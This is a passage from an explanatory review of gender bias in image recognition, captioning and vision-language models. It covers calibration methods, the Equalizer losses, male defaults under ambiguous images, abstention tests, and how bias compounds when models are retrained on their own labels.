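This result is compatible with the improvement in the 2017 score. RBA changes how often "man" and "woman" appear with each object, while leakage measures how much the outputs reveal about the person's gender. A model can have the right ratio of men to women for keyboards and still give systematically different object scores to women and men. The 2017 score is the more direct test of whether RBA reduces stereotyped gender labels, but the leakage result is more relevant to whether gender affects how well a model recognises objects.

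Wang and colleagues also point out that calibrating gender predictions cannot help a model that doesn't make any. RBA, for example, can't be applied to a system that predicts only the activity, because there are no predicted men and women to count.

### When the test images have a different mix

RBA needs a large batch of test images to estimate each activity's ratio, and Zhao and colleagues used the whole test set. The label for one photograph can therefore depend on the others in the batch. On its own, the photograph with a gap of 0.2 gets the label "woman", but among the ten it gets the label "man". A developer could run RBA on one batch and reuse the multipliers for later images, but this would work only if those images were similar to the batch.

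RBA and posterior regularization also assume that the batch has the same gender ratios as the training data. Suppose someone runs RBA on 100 photographs from an army kitchen where all the cooks are men, and the model initially labels all of them correctly. The upper limit allows only 38% men, so unless RBA changes some of the activities, it must label at least 62 of the men as women. Posterior regularization would shift the probabilities in the same direction.

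Smaller mismatches occur even in a random test set. By the rough calculation given earlier, the true ratio for perhaps four in ten imSitu verbs would differ from the training ratio by more than 0.05. For those verbs, a model that labelled every image correctly would break the limits, and RBA would have to introduce errors to meet them.

### The right ratio with the wrong labels

Individual labels can be wrong even when the ratio is correct. In the earlier mix of 100 cooks, 49 are clearly visible and 51 are hidden. The hidden cooks are 34 women and 17 men, but the model labels them all as women. It therefore makes 17 errors and labels only 16% of the 100 cooks as men.

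To reach 33% exactly, a correction must change 17 of the hidden cooks from "woman" to "man". Only a third of the hidden cooks are men, so on average about 6 of these changes will be right and 11 will be wrong. As with sampling, the errors are then split equally between women and men, but the total rises from 17 to about 23. Whether the exact ratio and equal split are worth six more errors depends on what the labels are for.

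Stereotypes can also affect which hidden cooks RBA relabels. It first changes the labels with the smallest gaps, and when the person isn't visible, the size of the gap depends on the surroundings. If the model associates grills with men, RBA is more likely to change the label to "man" for a hidden woman beside a grill than for a hidden man beside a tidy kitchen counter. The total number of men would be right, but the model would still use the scene to guess each person's gender.

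## Captioning and vision-language models when gender cannot be seen

With RBA and the other corrections applied after training, a model must still choose between "woman" and "man", even for a cook whose face is outside the frame. A captioning model, which describes a photograph in a sentence, can write "a person" instead, but its training captions do little to encourage this. *Women Also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018) reports that the people who captioned COCO photographs named a gender even when the image couldn't confirm it, as with a snowboarder whose clothes hide every cue.

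### Two extra losses

To counter this, they built Equalizer, an ordinary captioner with two extra training losses. The captioner turns the photograph into features, then writes one word at a time based on the image and the words before it. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, falls as the captioner assigns a higher probability to each word of the human caption.

The first extra loss, the Appearance Confusion Loss, uses a copy $I'$ of each training photograph in which a patch of average colour covers the person's outline. Wherever the human caption has "woman" or "man", the captioner pays the difference between the two probabilities:

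$$C=\left|\,p(\text{woman}\mid I')-p(\text{man}\mid I')\,\right|$$

The loss is 0.3 when "man" has a probability of 0.6 and "woman" has 0.3. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal, whether each is 0.3 with the rest on "person" or the whole probability is split evenly between "man" and "woman". The loss therefore makes "person" easier to choose but doesn't require it.

The Confident Loss applies to the original photograph. If it shows a woman, the loss is

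$$F^W=\frac{p(\text{man}\mid I)}{p(\text{woman}\mid I)+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For a man, the two genders swap places. With 0.5 on "woman", 0.2 on "man" and 0.3 on "person", the loss is about 0.4. It would still be about 0.4 with 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93, so the captioner can satisfy this loss and go on writing "person". Total training loss is the usual loss plus the Confident Loss plus ten times the confusion loss.

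Hendricks and colleagues tested Equalizer on an unbalanced set of COCO photographs, with about three men for every woman, and on a balanced set of 500 women and 500 men. A caption counts as an error only if it names the wrong gender. The last two columns give the percentages of captions that name the right gender, the wrong gender and no gender for the unbalanced set.

| Captioner | Error, 3 to 1 (%) | Error, balanced (%) | Women: right / wrong / none | Men: right / wrong / none |
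|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8 | 19.3 | 46 / 34 / 20 | 75 / 4 / 21 |
| Photographs of women repeated in training | 12.9 | 18.3 | 48 / 34 / 19 | 76 / 4 / 20 |
| More weight on gendered words | 13.6 | 16.3 | 61 / 30 / 10 | 88 / 7 / 5 |
| Confusion loss only | 12.4 | 17.4 | 51 / 30 / 19 | 75 / 5 / 20 |
| Confident Loss only | 7.6 | 10.1 | 56 / 16 / 28 | 68 / 4 / 28 |
| Equalizer (both losses) | 7.0 | 8.1 | 57 / 13 / 30 | 59 / 5 / 36 |

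The uncorrected captioner gave a third of the women the wrong gender, and Equalizer reduced this to 13%. The uncorrected captioner rarely got men's gender wrong, and Equalizer mainly changed their captions by naming their gender less often. Unlike RBA, Equalizer handles one photograph at a time and doesn't assume that the test photographs have the same gender ratio as the training photographs. Its error rate was nearly the same on both test sets.

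Most of the improvement came from the Confident Loss. The Confusion Loss, designed for hidden people, hardly helped on its own. But these test photographs were not masked, so they don't directly show what Equalizer writes when the person is hidden. A comparison with the annotators' captions gives more direct evidence. Hendricks and colleagues counted the subject of a photograph as a man or a woman only if enough of its five human captions used that gender. When they required at least three, Equalizer matched the annotators' choice of "man", "woman" or a neutral word more often than the other versions did.

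They also used heat maps to find the point in each photograph that mattered most for the gendered word. This point was on the person 47.5% of the time for Equalizer, 37.0% for the uncorrected captioner and 21.0% for a point chosen at random. Even Equalizer's strongest cue was outside the person in just over half of the photographs.

### The right gender in the wrong scene

Both losses act only on the word for the person, and Wang and Russakovsky found that the rest of the caption could get worse. For one photograph, the uncorrected captioner described a man riding a motorcycle with a dog on the back, while Equalizer described a woman sitting on a bench next to a dog. For another, the caption changed from a man selling bananas at a market to a woman in a red dress holding an umbrella. Equalizer corrected the gender but introduced a stereotyped error about the scene. In these captions, activity-to-gender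 amplification fell but gender-to-activity amplification rose.

Word order may explain this. Once the captioner has written "woman" near the start of a caption, words that often followed it in the training captions become more probable. Wang and Russakovsky give only a few example captions and say that the increase affects certain objects, so it is unknown how common these errors are.

Hendricks and colleagues would have missed this, because they checked objects with a measure like the 2017 score, which mixes the two directions. Men were 40% of the people with motorcycles in the human captions, 81% in the uncorrected captions and 65% in Equalizer's, so by this measure Equalizer was simply an improvement.

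### Should a model name gender at all?

Wang and Russakovsky doubt that many applications need gender predictions. For some uses, they suggest the simpler remedy of replacing "man" and "woman" in captions with "person". They cite Keyes (2018), who advises against building automatic gender recognition.

Captions without gendered words give less detail about people. More than half of the roughly 200,000 words for people in COCO's training captions are gendered, and Hendricks and colleagues object that a captioner that avoided such words would make no gender errors but would not describe people as humans do. The lost detail may matter in a family album, where "grandmother" is a useful word, but it probably doesn't in an index of cooking photographs.

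Neutral wording also doesn't correct gender-to-activity errors. If a captioner wrongly adds an umbrella because the photograph shows a woman, changing "woman" to "person" hides the reason for the error but leaves the umbrella in the caption. Finding such errors requires knowing which people in the test photographs are women, so Wang and Russakovsky want to keep gender labels for audits, ideally self-reported ones.

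An image search engine can favour one gender without ever writing "man" or "woman", so measuring this bias requires photographs labelled by gender. *VISOGENDER* (Hall, Gonçalves Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) collected 690 photographs of people in 23 occupations, balanced by the gender that annotators perceived. When searching these photographs with neutral phrases such as "the doctor and their patient", most models ranked masculine-looking people higher.

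Developers can keep the labels for audits alone and still build a model that doesn't predict gender. But to score well on some audits, a model must recognise gender accurately. In another VISOGENDER test, for example, it must choose between "his" and "her" for the person in the photograph. The researchers warn that this ability could be misused for surveillance.

### From captioners to vision-language models

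*Worst of Both Worlds* (Srinivasan and Bisk, 2021), an early study of models trained on both images and text, also found that a person's gender affected predictions about objects. It tested VL-BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on photographs with captions such as "The person is carrying a" followed by a blank. For each of six objects, the study used 12 photographs, half of them showing men. VL-BERT gave a higher probability to purses and aprons when the photograph showed a woman, and to briefcases and beer when it showed a man. In some cases the person's gender influenced the prediction more than an object in plain view, such as a purse in a man's hand.

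They then compared VL-BERT with BERT, a similar model trained only on text, on 40 objects that people associate with one gender. Most of VL-BERT's associations also matched the stereotypes. But training on images and captions had shifted the associations of most objects, including many that people associate with women, towards men.

### Fifteen occupations with no visible gender

Current vision-language models shift much further towards men when they have to guess. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, used an image generator to make pictures of people at work whose faces were missing or covered. A human annotator removed any picture with a visible sign of gender, which left 60 for each of 15 occupations. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on these pictures: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL,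 LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2.5.

The first prompt was to describe what the person was doing. The Qwen models and InternVL almost always used "the person" or other neutral words. LLaVA named a gender in about a quarter of its answers, and it described men roughly six times as often as women. It described 80% of delivery drivers and 57% of cleaners as men.

For the second prompt, the model had to guess in one word whether the person was male or female. The table shows the percentage of "male" answers for each occupation, next to women's share of that occupation in the United States.

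| Occupation | Women in the workforce (%) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Firefighter | 5.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7.0 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Delivery driver | 7.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chef | 26.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scientist | 49.4 | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Florist | 66.0 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
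| Waiter | 69.8 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Librarian | 84.9 | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Cleaner | 86.4 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93.2 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

If the pictures matched the workforce, about 42% of the people in them would be men. The models answered "male" for 76% to 88%.

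The models called hairdressers and babysitters men, although a model that chose the more common gender for each occupation when unsure would have called them women. Stereotypes still had some influence, since all four models called most makeup artists female and none called any firefighter female. But most of the errors came from a general male default rather than from exaggerating each occupation's stereotype. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to give reasons before guessing a florist's gender, it wrote that people associate flower shops with women but that the job isn't gender-specific, then guessed "male".

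The details of the pictures seem to matter too. Qwen2.5-VL labelled 42% of pilots as female but only 12% of hairdressers, which matches neither the share of women in those jobs nor a single default applied to every occupation.

The male default could make the 2017 score misleading. Suppose a role labeller had the same default and labelled some female cooks as men when their gender could not be seen. The women's share of predicted cooks would fall below the 67% in imSitu's training set, which would register as less bias on the score even though every error misgendered a woman. For activities where men outnumber women, such as driving, the same default would register as amplification. A role labeller fine-tuned on imSitu might instead learn each activity's gender ratio, but the occupation study did not test one.

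### What the image patches encode

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also looked for gender associations inside the models. A vision-language model divides an image into small patches and passes a list of numbers for each patch through a stack of layers. Their measure, the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS), shows which gender the patches are closer to at each layer:

1. Take 21 words associated with women, such as "mother" and "actress", and 21 associated with men, and record how the model represents each one.
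2. At the chosen layer, convert a patch's numbers into the same space as the words, using an existing method called LatentLens.
3. Find the 20 listed words closest to the patch. Count each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, and take the average. With 15 female words and 5 male ones, the patch scores 0.5.
4. Average the scores of the 5% of patches that lean most strongly in either direction. This is the score for the image.

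Several checks support the measure. Ten scenes without people scored 0.001 on average. Adding a man or a woman to a kitchen moved the score in the expected direction, and the change was concentrated on the person. Shuffling the gender labels of the words removed 98% of the signal. A separate classifier, trained to recognise gender on 200 pictures of visible people, correlated moderately with LALS on the ambiguous pictures (0.52).

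In pictures of firefighters and construction workers, the patches leaned towards men at every layer. For nurses and makeup artists, they leaned towards women at every layer, though less strongly in the last few. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, they leaned towards women in the middle layers, but the signal then dropped sharply and in some cases crossed to the male side. The models mostly answered "male" for these occupations. No occupation showed the opposite pattern, leaning towards men inside the models and towards women in the answers.

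Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret this drop as a filter in the late layers that suppresses female associations. Most of the pattern was already present in a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests and avoid offensive answers. When they gave the model the names of female-stereotyped occupations without images, the female association grew in the late layers, so the drop doesn't seem to come from the model's knowledge of the words.

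One experiment tested whether the middle layers affect the answer by removing a single gender direction from the image patches at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, using 20 pictures for each of seven occupations. "Female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, while firefighters stayed at zero. The fall for librarians, from 50% to 40%, was a difference of only two pictures. Adding a female direction turned "male" answers into "female" ones, but adding a random direction of the same size did not. Together, these results are good evidence that the model uses the gender information in its middle layers.

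The evidence for a late filter is weaker. In models of this type, the answer comes from the last text position, which receives information from the patches through the layers below. A drop in what the patches contain after the final layer therefore cannot affect the answer, although a drop a few layers earlier could. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say they have not located the mechanism, and they did not test how much the curves depend on LatentLens.

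### How far the male default extends

The study's main limitation is its pictures, because a figure with no visible sign of gender may still contain evidence about it. If women more often have long hair or other recognisable cues, a figure without them is somewhat more likely to be a man. The study compares the models with workforce statistics, not with people's guesses about the same pictures, so it doesn't show how far people would share the models' default.

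Clothing colour also affected the models' guesses. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the male signal in Qwen2-VL, and the female signal for nurses was more than twice as strong with pink scrubs as with blue ones. The clothing colours in the generated images for each occupation could therefore have influenced the results.

A check with real photographs gave similar curves across the layers, with a correlation of 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses. The check used only ten photographs per condition, and the set for nurses also included doctors. The study covers occupations, while role labelling deals with activities, and an activity such as cooking may not evoke the same associations as the word "chef".

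Image generators must also assign a gender when a request doesn't give one, but they don't show the strong male default found in models that describe pictures. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that men appeared in 93.0% of the pictures for stereotypically male professions, 22.5% for stereotypically female ones, and 68.3% for other professions. The last figure shows some preference for men, but that preference did not override the stereotypes.

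### Larger models and the option to abstain

A forced guess has no correct answer if the picture doesn't show gender. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, let 23 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer "unknown" instead. Unlike the faceless workers, the people in their test are clearly visible, but their roles are unknown. In one example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them is the secretary. The model can choose the person on the left, the person on the right or "unknown", and "unknown" is always correct.

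The researchers compared written versions of the stories with generated images. The table shows how often some of the models chose "unknown". The results combine gender with six other categories, including age, race and religion.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Story in words (%) | Image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 48 | 7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 | 68 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 | 91 | 66 |
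| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 | 95 | 85 |
| InternVL2.5 | 8 | 78 | 56 |
| InternVL3.5 | 38 | 91 | 38 |
| Qwen3.6 | 27 | 94 | 80 |
| Qwen3.6, mixture of experts | 35 | 96 | 54 |

All 23 models abstained less often with images than without them, by 29 percentage points on average. Larger models did better within the Qwen2.5-VL family, but the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 did worse than the 8-billion-parameter version, which chose "unknown" for 57% of the images. The two Qwen3.6 models were released together, and the mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of its network at a time, abstained far less often than the other.

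When the 23 models did choose a person from an image, the choice matched the stereotype in about 73% of cases. Poor vision doesn't explain the results, because seven models tested in a separate check identified the man or woman correctly 99.7% of the time.

This test included three of the models from the occupation study. One of them, Qwen2-VL, had used neutral words in nearly all its descriptions but chose "unknown" for only 21% of the images. Neutral descriptions therefore don't reliably predict how a model will answer when asked to choose. Neither study included the strongest closed models of 2026, and extrapolating to them is risky because the results for model size were mixed.

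Examples in the prompt can also change which gender a model makes more errors about. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* tests six models with up to eight solved examples before each new photograph. Examples showing only men increased errors about women, and examples showing only women increased errors about men. On VISOGENDER's "his" or "her" test, MiniCPM's error rate was at first 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples showing only women, it was 27.2 points higher for men.

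The effect was much smaller in captions, where models can write "person". The type of examples changed the error rate for women by at most 1.5 points on COCO. In question answering, where the answers didn't involve gender, the examples made almost no difference to the gap between women and men. The person's gender was visible in all these photographs, so the study doesn't show how examples would affect guesses about people whose gender can't be seen.

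### Making neutral wording more common

A user can prompt a model not to name a gender when the photograph doesn't show one. In *BioPro*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on real COCO photographs, including 3,410 that annotators had marked "unsure" because the person was obscured or seen from behind. (This is not the Lin who wrote *The Demon is in Ambiguity*.) The table shows the percentage of captions with gendered words. LLaVA-NeXT is the LLaVA model that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested.

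| Method | LLaVA-1.5, gender unclear | LLaVA-1.5, gender clear | LLaVA-NeXT, gender unclear | LLaVA-NeXT, gender clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36.2 | 80.3 | 15.9 | 72.6 |
| Stronger of two prompts | 16.3 | 54.9 | 7.1 | 38.7 |
| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 |
| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 | 69.0 | 93.4 |

The prompt more than halved the gendered words in captions of photographs where gender was unclear, but it also removed many where gender was clear. LIBRA, an earlier tool that edits finished captions to reduce gender bias, made the problem much worse for people whose gender could not be seen.

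BioPro changes the model's internal representation of the photograph. Lin and colleagues compared 5,000 pairs of generated images that differed only in the person's gender, and found the main directions in which the representations differed. If $U$ contains these directions, BioPro removes them from a representation $h$:

$$h'=h-UU^{\top}h$$

It does this only when $h$ has a small component along the strongest gender direction, which suggests the photograph doesn't show gender clearly. This selection preserved more of the gendered words for clear photographs.

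Whether BioPro is better than the stronger prompt depends on how much it matters to keep gendered words in captions for photographs that show gender clearly. Lin and colleagues combine the loss of these words and the gendered captions for unclear photographs into a single score, where lower is better. LLaVA-NeXT scores 15.9 without correction, 14.9 with BioPro and 34.6 with the stronger prompt. Someone who agrees with Wang and Russakovsky that captions rarely need gender would prefer the prompt, because they wouldn't count the lost words against it.

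Models can also be trained on neutral wording. Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, trained three families of pretrained models for one more pass through a set of captioned images. They replaced words such as "woman" and "sister" with "person" and "sibling", in 15% of captions at first and in all of them by the end.

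In a test that hid gendered words in captions, one of the models, LXMERT, then filled the gap with a neutral word 37% of the time, up from about 20%. It tended to do so where the original model had been least confident. Cabello and colleagues presume that the person's appearance is unclear in these images, which is where neutral wording is most useful. Their accuracy figures need careful reading because they count a neutral word as correct for any image.

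They then fine-tuned the models on other tasks. The differences in accuracy between questions about men, women and people of unstated gender shrank for most models on one set of visual questions, as did the differences in image search. Performance usually fell only slightly. The larger ALBEF model's accuracy, for example, fell from 74.4% to 74.1% on visual questions and from 82.4% to 81.0% on a harder reasoning task. Most results come from a single training run.

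After fine-tuning, gender-to-activity amplification fell for some models and rose for others, and the amount of bias before fine-tuning did not predict the amount afterwards. A developer who fine-tuned a gender-neutral model as a role labeller would therefore have to measure amplification again. The agent labels in imSitu are often "man" or "woman", and training on them could undo the model's tendency to write "person".

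## What happens when a model is retrained on its own labels

A model's training labels can come from an earlier model. Taori and Hashimoto describe a collection of online photographs where some users write their own tags and others accept the tags a model suggests. If the developer later collects these photographs to train a new version, the old model's mistakes become part of the training data. If a role labeller labels too many cooks as women, the new training data would be more skewed than the original, and the new version could exaggerate that skew further.

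### The feedback procedure

To study this, they simulated the process on existing datasets:

1. Train a model on $n_0$ images that people have labelled.
2. Add $m$ new images with human labels and $k$ new images with labels from the current model.
3. Train a new model from scratch on everything collected so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The researchers never remove anything from the dataset, so a wrong label from the first round is still there in the last round. They always take new images from the same source as the originals. After each round, they compare the bias in the latest model's predictions with the bias in the original human labels.

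### A limit on how far the bias can grow

The limit depends on a property called consistent calibration. A training method has this property, with error $\delta$, if the bias in its predictions differs from the bias in its training labels by at most $\delta$, on average over training runs:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,f(x))\right]\right|\le\delta$$

Here $y$ is the label of image $x$, $f(x)$ is the model's prediction and $\phi$ is the measure of bias. If $\phi$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, the formula compares women's share of the labels with their share of the predictions. The inequality must hold for every possible labelling of the images, because the labels change from round to round.

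Taori and Hashimoto prove that for such a method, the bias never moves further from that of the original labels than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

To see why, suppose every model adds the full $\delta$ to the bias of its training data. If the data already exceed the original bias by $b$, the model's labels exceed it by $b+\delta$. Only a fraction $k/(m+k)$ of the new labels come from the model, and the human labels have no excess. The data stop getting worse when the new labels are no more biased than the old ones:

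$$b=\frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{k}{m}\,\delta$$

The next model adds another $\delta$, which gives the limit. If $\delta$ is one percentage point and the model supplies 80% of the new labels, the bias can grow by at most five points, however many rounds there are. Without new human labels, $m$ is zero and there is no finite limit.

The proof also assumes that $\delta$ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, and that the kind of images and the way people label them stay the same. The researchers estimate $\delta$ from the first model's error, which gives only a lower bound on the true value because it tests a single way of labelling the images.

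### Sixteen rounds on imSitu

For imSitu, they used the ResNet-18 CRF described earlier, starting with 20,000 images and adding 5,000 per round. They reduced each image's three annotations to one by majority vote. They measured bias as women's share of the predicted agents in activities where women are 60% to 80% of the agents in the data.

The first model had already raised this share from about 70% to about 90%, so $\delta$ was about 0.20. The table shows the limits this implies and the results after 16 rounds, averaged over three runs.

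| New labels from the model | $m$ | $k$ | Largest possible rise | Limit on women's share | Women's share after 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.20 × 5 = 1.00 | 170% | 97% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.20 × 2 = 0.40 | 110% | 95% |

Both limits are above 100%, so they rule nothing out. They don't predict that the share will approach 100% either, only that the theorem can't guarantee it will stay lower. A sharper version of the theorem takes the size of the dataset in each round into account. Let $n_t$ be the number of images after round $t$ and $b_t$ the largest possible excess bias in their labels, with $b_0=0$. Each round combines the old labels with $k$ model labels, whose excess can be larger by $\delta$, and $m$ human labels with no excess:

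$$b_t=\frac{n_{t-1}\,b_{t-1}+k\,(b_{t-1}+\delta)}{n_t}$$

The limit after $t$ rounds is $b_t+\delta$. With $\delta=0.20$, this version passes 100% in the fifth round when the model supplies 80% of the new labels, and in the thirteenth when it supplies half.

Men are 30% of the agents in the human labels but only 10% of those the first model predicted, so most of the final skew was there before any retraining. Sixteen rounds of retraining lowered men's share to 3% or 5%, which added only 7 or 5 points to the first model's 20-point skew. But the share had only 10 points left to lose, and it fell by at least half.

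More human labels helped surprisingly little. In the half-and-half run, people had labelled 60,000 of the final 100,000 images, and by a rough estimate women were 79% of the relevant agents in the training data. Yet women were 95% of the agents the last model predicted. Human labels limit the skew in the data, but each new model still adds to it.

In activities that lean towards men, women's share fell instead. Where women were 20% to 40% of the agents in the human labels, their share of the predictions fell below 10% within 16 rounds. Monitoring only the total number of women could miss both changes, because they partly cancel out.

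Taori and Hashimoto don't describe a comparison run in which people labelled all the new images. Such a run would show how much the bias falls with more data alone, and therefore how much harm the model's labels did. The experiment also used nearly all of imSitu, so it doesn't show whether the shares would have kept rising.

### A classifier that stayed stable

The same procedure increased bias only slightly in a test on small computer-generated images of animals and vehicles. Half of the images showed dogs, and the measure of bias was the share of predictions that were "dog". The researchers started with 50,000 images and ran 90 rounds of 5,000 new images each. The share of "dog" predictions rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and by 0.3 points when it supplied half.

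The classifier was accurate from the start and fitted its training labels closely, so it behaved as if it were sampling labels in the training proportions, as such classifiers often do. As the dataset grew, bias increased but average accuracy also improved, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the increase in bias.

The two image tests differ in too many ways to show that sampling made the difference, but a test on text isolates its effect better. GPT-2, a small language model, completed sentences, and the researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. When the model sampled its words, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable completion, which is similar to choosing a top prediction, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. This second increase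 exceeded the theoretical limit, probably because the estimate of $\delta$ was too low.

Training the model five times as long, so that it overfitted, reduced the final number to 0.8 without sampling. But the overfitted model was much worse at predicting new text and copied more from its training data. The researchers did not try sampling or overfitting with the role labeller.

### Which labels reach the next model

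In the imSitu experiment, every label the model produced went into the next training set. Real users might correct an obviously wrong tag or not post the photograph online. Taori and Hashimoto list this kind of selection as a topic for future work, along with feedback loops that involve several models and changes in how people label images.

Retraining only on labels the model is confident about could help or hurt, depending on how well calibrated the model is. A calibrated model would be confident about the gender of few hidden people, so most of the labels kept would be for people who are clearly visible. An overconfident model could confidently label every hidden cook a woman, and the filter would keep all of those labels.

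Letting a model decline to answer is a more direct filter. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used multimodal models to produce gender labels for training a classifier, which then labelled people in a very large web collection. It prompted the models to answer only if they were sure and the image contained visual cues, and it included "unclear" as an option. The models' agreement was substantial but not perfect.

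*Fairness Without Labels*, the face study that balanced the numbers of predicted women and men, also retrained a model on machine labels, and the gap between the genders narrowed. Balancing the totals would not be enough for a role labeller, though, because it could still leave too many women among the cooks and too many men among the drivers.

Another approach is to keep all machine labels out of the training data. Google researchers began watermarking their translation system's output because they worried about training the system on its own translations.

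### Training on machine-written captions

Many developers now use machine labels on purpose. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes an industrial vision model trained partly on captions from an in-house multimodal model, which had been trained on Facebook and Instagram videos. Another language model rewrote the captions to remove repetition. *TextTeacher* (2026), which also uses generated captions to train vision models, warns that gender bias could pass from the captions into a model's visual features, where it may be hard to detect.

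Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, measured the effect of one round of training. They used three methods to write more detailed captions for COCO photographs, then trained the captioner BLIP on each set of captions. The table compares the training captions with the ones BLIP then wrote for new photographs. LIC is the leakage score for captions, on a scale where human captions score zero.

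| Training captions | Wrong gender, training captions (%) | Wrong gender, trained captioner (%) | LIC, training captions | LIC, trained captioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| CapsFusion | 1.4 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| FuseCap | 3.2 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.5 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 14.3 |

All three captioners trained on machine-written text named the wrong gender more often than the one trained on human captions, but for ShareGPT4V the difference was only 0.3 points, and its LIC score fell after training. Caption length also complicates the comparison. ShareGPT4V's captions average 166 tokens and the human ones 11, so they give an attacker far more clues to the person's gender. The results are fair evidence that a captioner inherits bias from machine captions, but not that the bias grows at every step.

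Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, retrained BLIP-2, the model that Pruss and colleagues fine-tuned as a role labeller, for ten generations. It trained on its own captions for 1,000 COCO images, with no new human captions. The captions became less grammatical but used a larger vocabulary. Hu and colleagues did not measure gender bias in the captions, so this experiment can't show whether a newer model would repeat the imSitu result.

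The best recent evidence on gender over several rounds of retraining comes from text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on professional biographies and then on biographies it wrote itself. They measured how much its accuracy in recognising an occupation differed between women and men. When the model continued biographies from their first 30 tokens, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round and 19.4 by the fifth. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge barely changed in the first round and fell later.

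When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap score rose to 18.8 in the second round but returned to 13.5 by the fifth, as accuracy fell. Proskurina and colleagues also report that bias grew when they restarted from the base model each round, a method closer to the imSitu procedure.

### When the images change as well

The theorem doesn't cover loops in which a model also produces the images, and bias in those loops often moves in a different direction. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced between 20% and 100% of the photographs in two datasets with generated ones but kept the original captions. Gender bias did not rise consistently. As the share of generated images rose to 100%, one captioner's rate of gender errors went from 5.0% to 4.1%, while another's rose unevenly from 11.0% to 13.2%. The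 original captions often specify the person's gender, so the generator determines it less often. Chen and colleagues also suggest that blurred faces in the generated images kept the models from learning about gender.

Hu and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on its own pictures. In general, its pictures of people at work shifted steadily towards women over ten generations, even for occupations where it already showed mostly women. The pictures also became more saturated in colour. Reducing the saturation after each generation reversed the shift for most occupations, so the shift was probably a side effect of the training and not the result of an existing stereotype.

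A loop between models can change the gender ratio without any retraining. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA describe photographs of activities and an image generator draw new pictures from the descriptions. Women's share rose from 23% to 66% for dance and music and from 9% to 20% for sports, while most other activities changed less. The descriptions almost always used neutral words such as "person". This wording prevents a wrong gender label in the caption but discards the gender visible in the photograph, so the generator had to assign one again.
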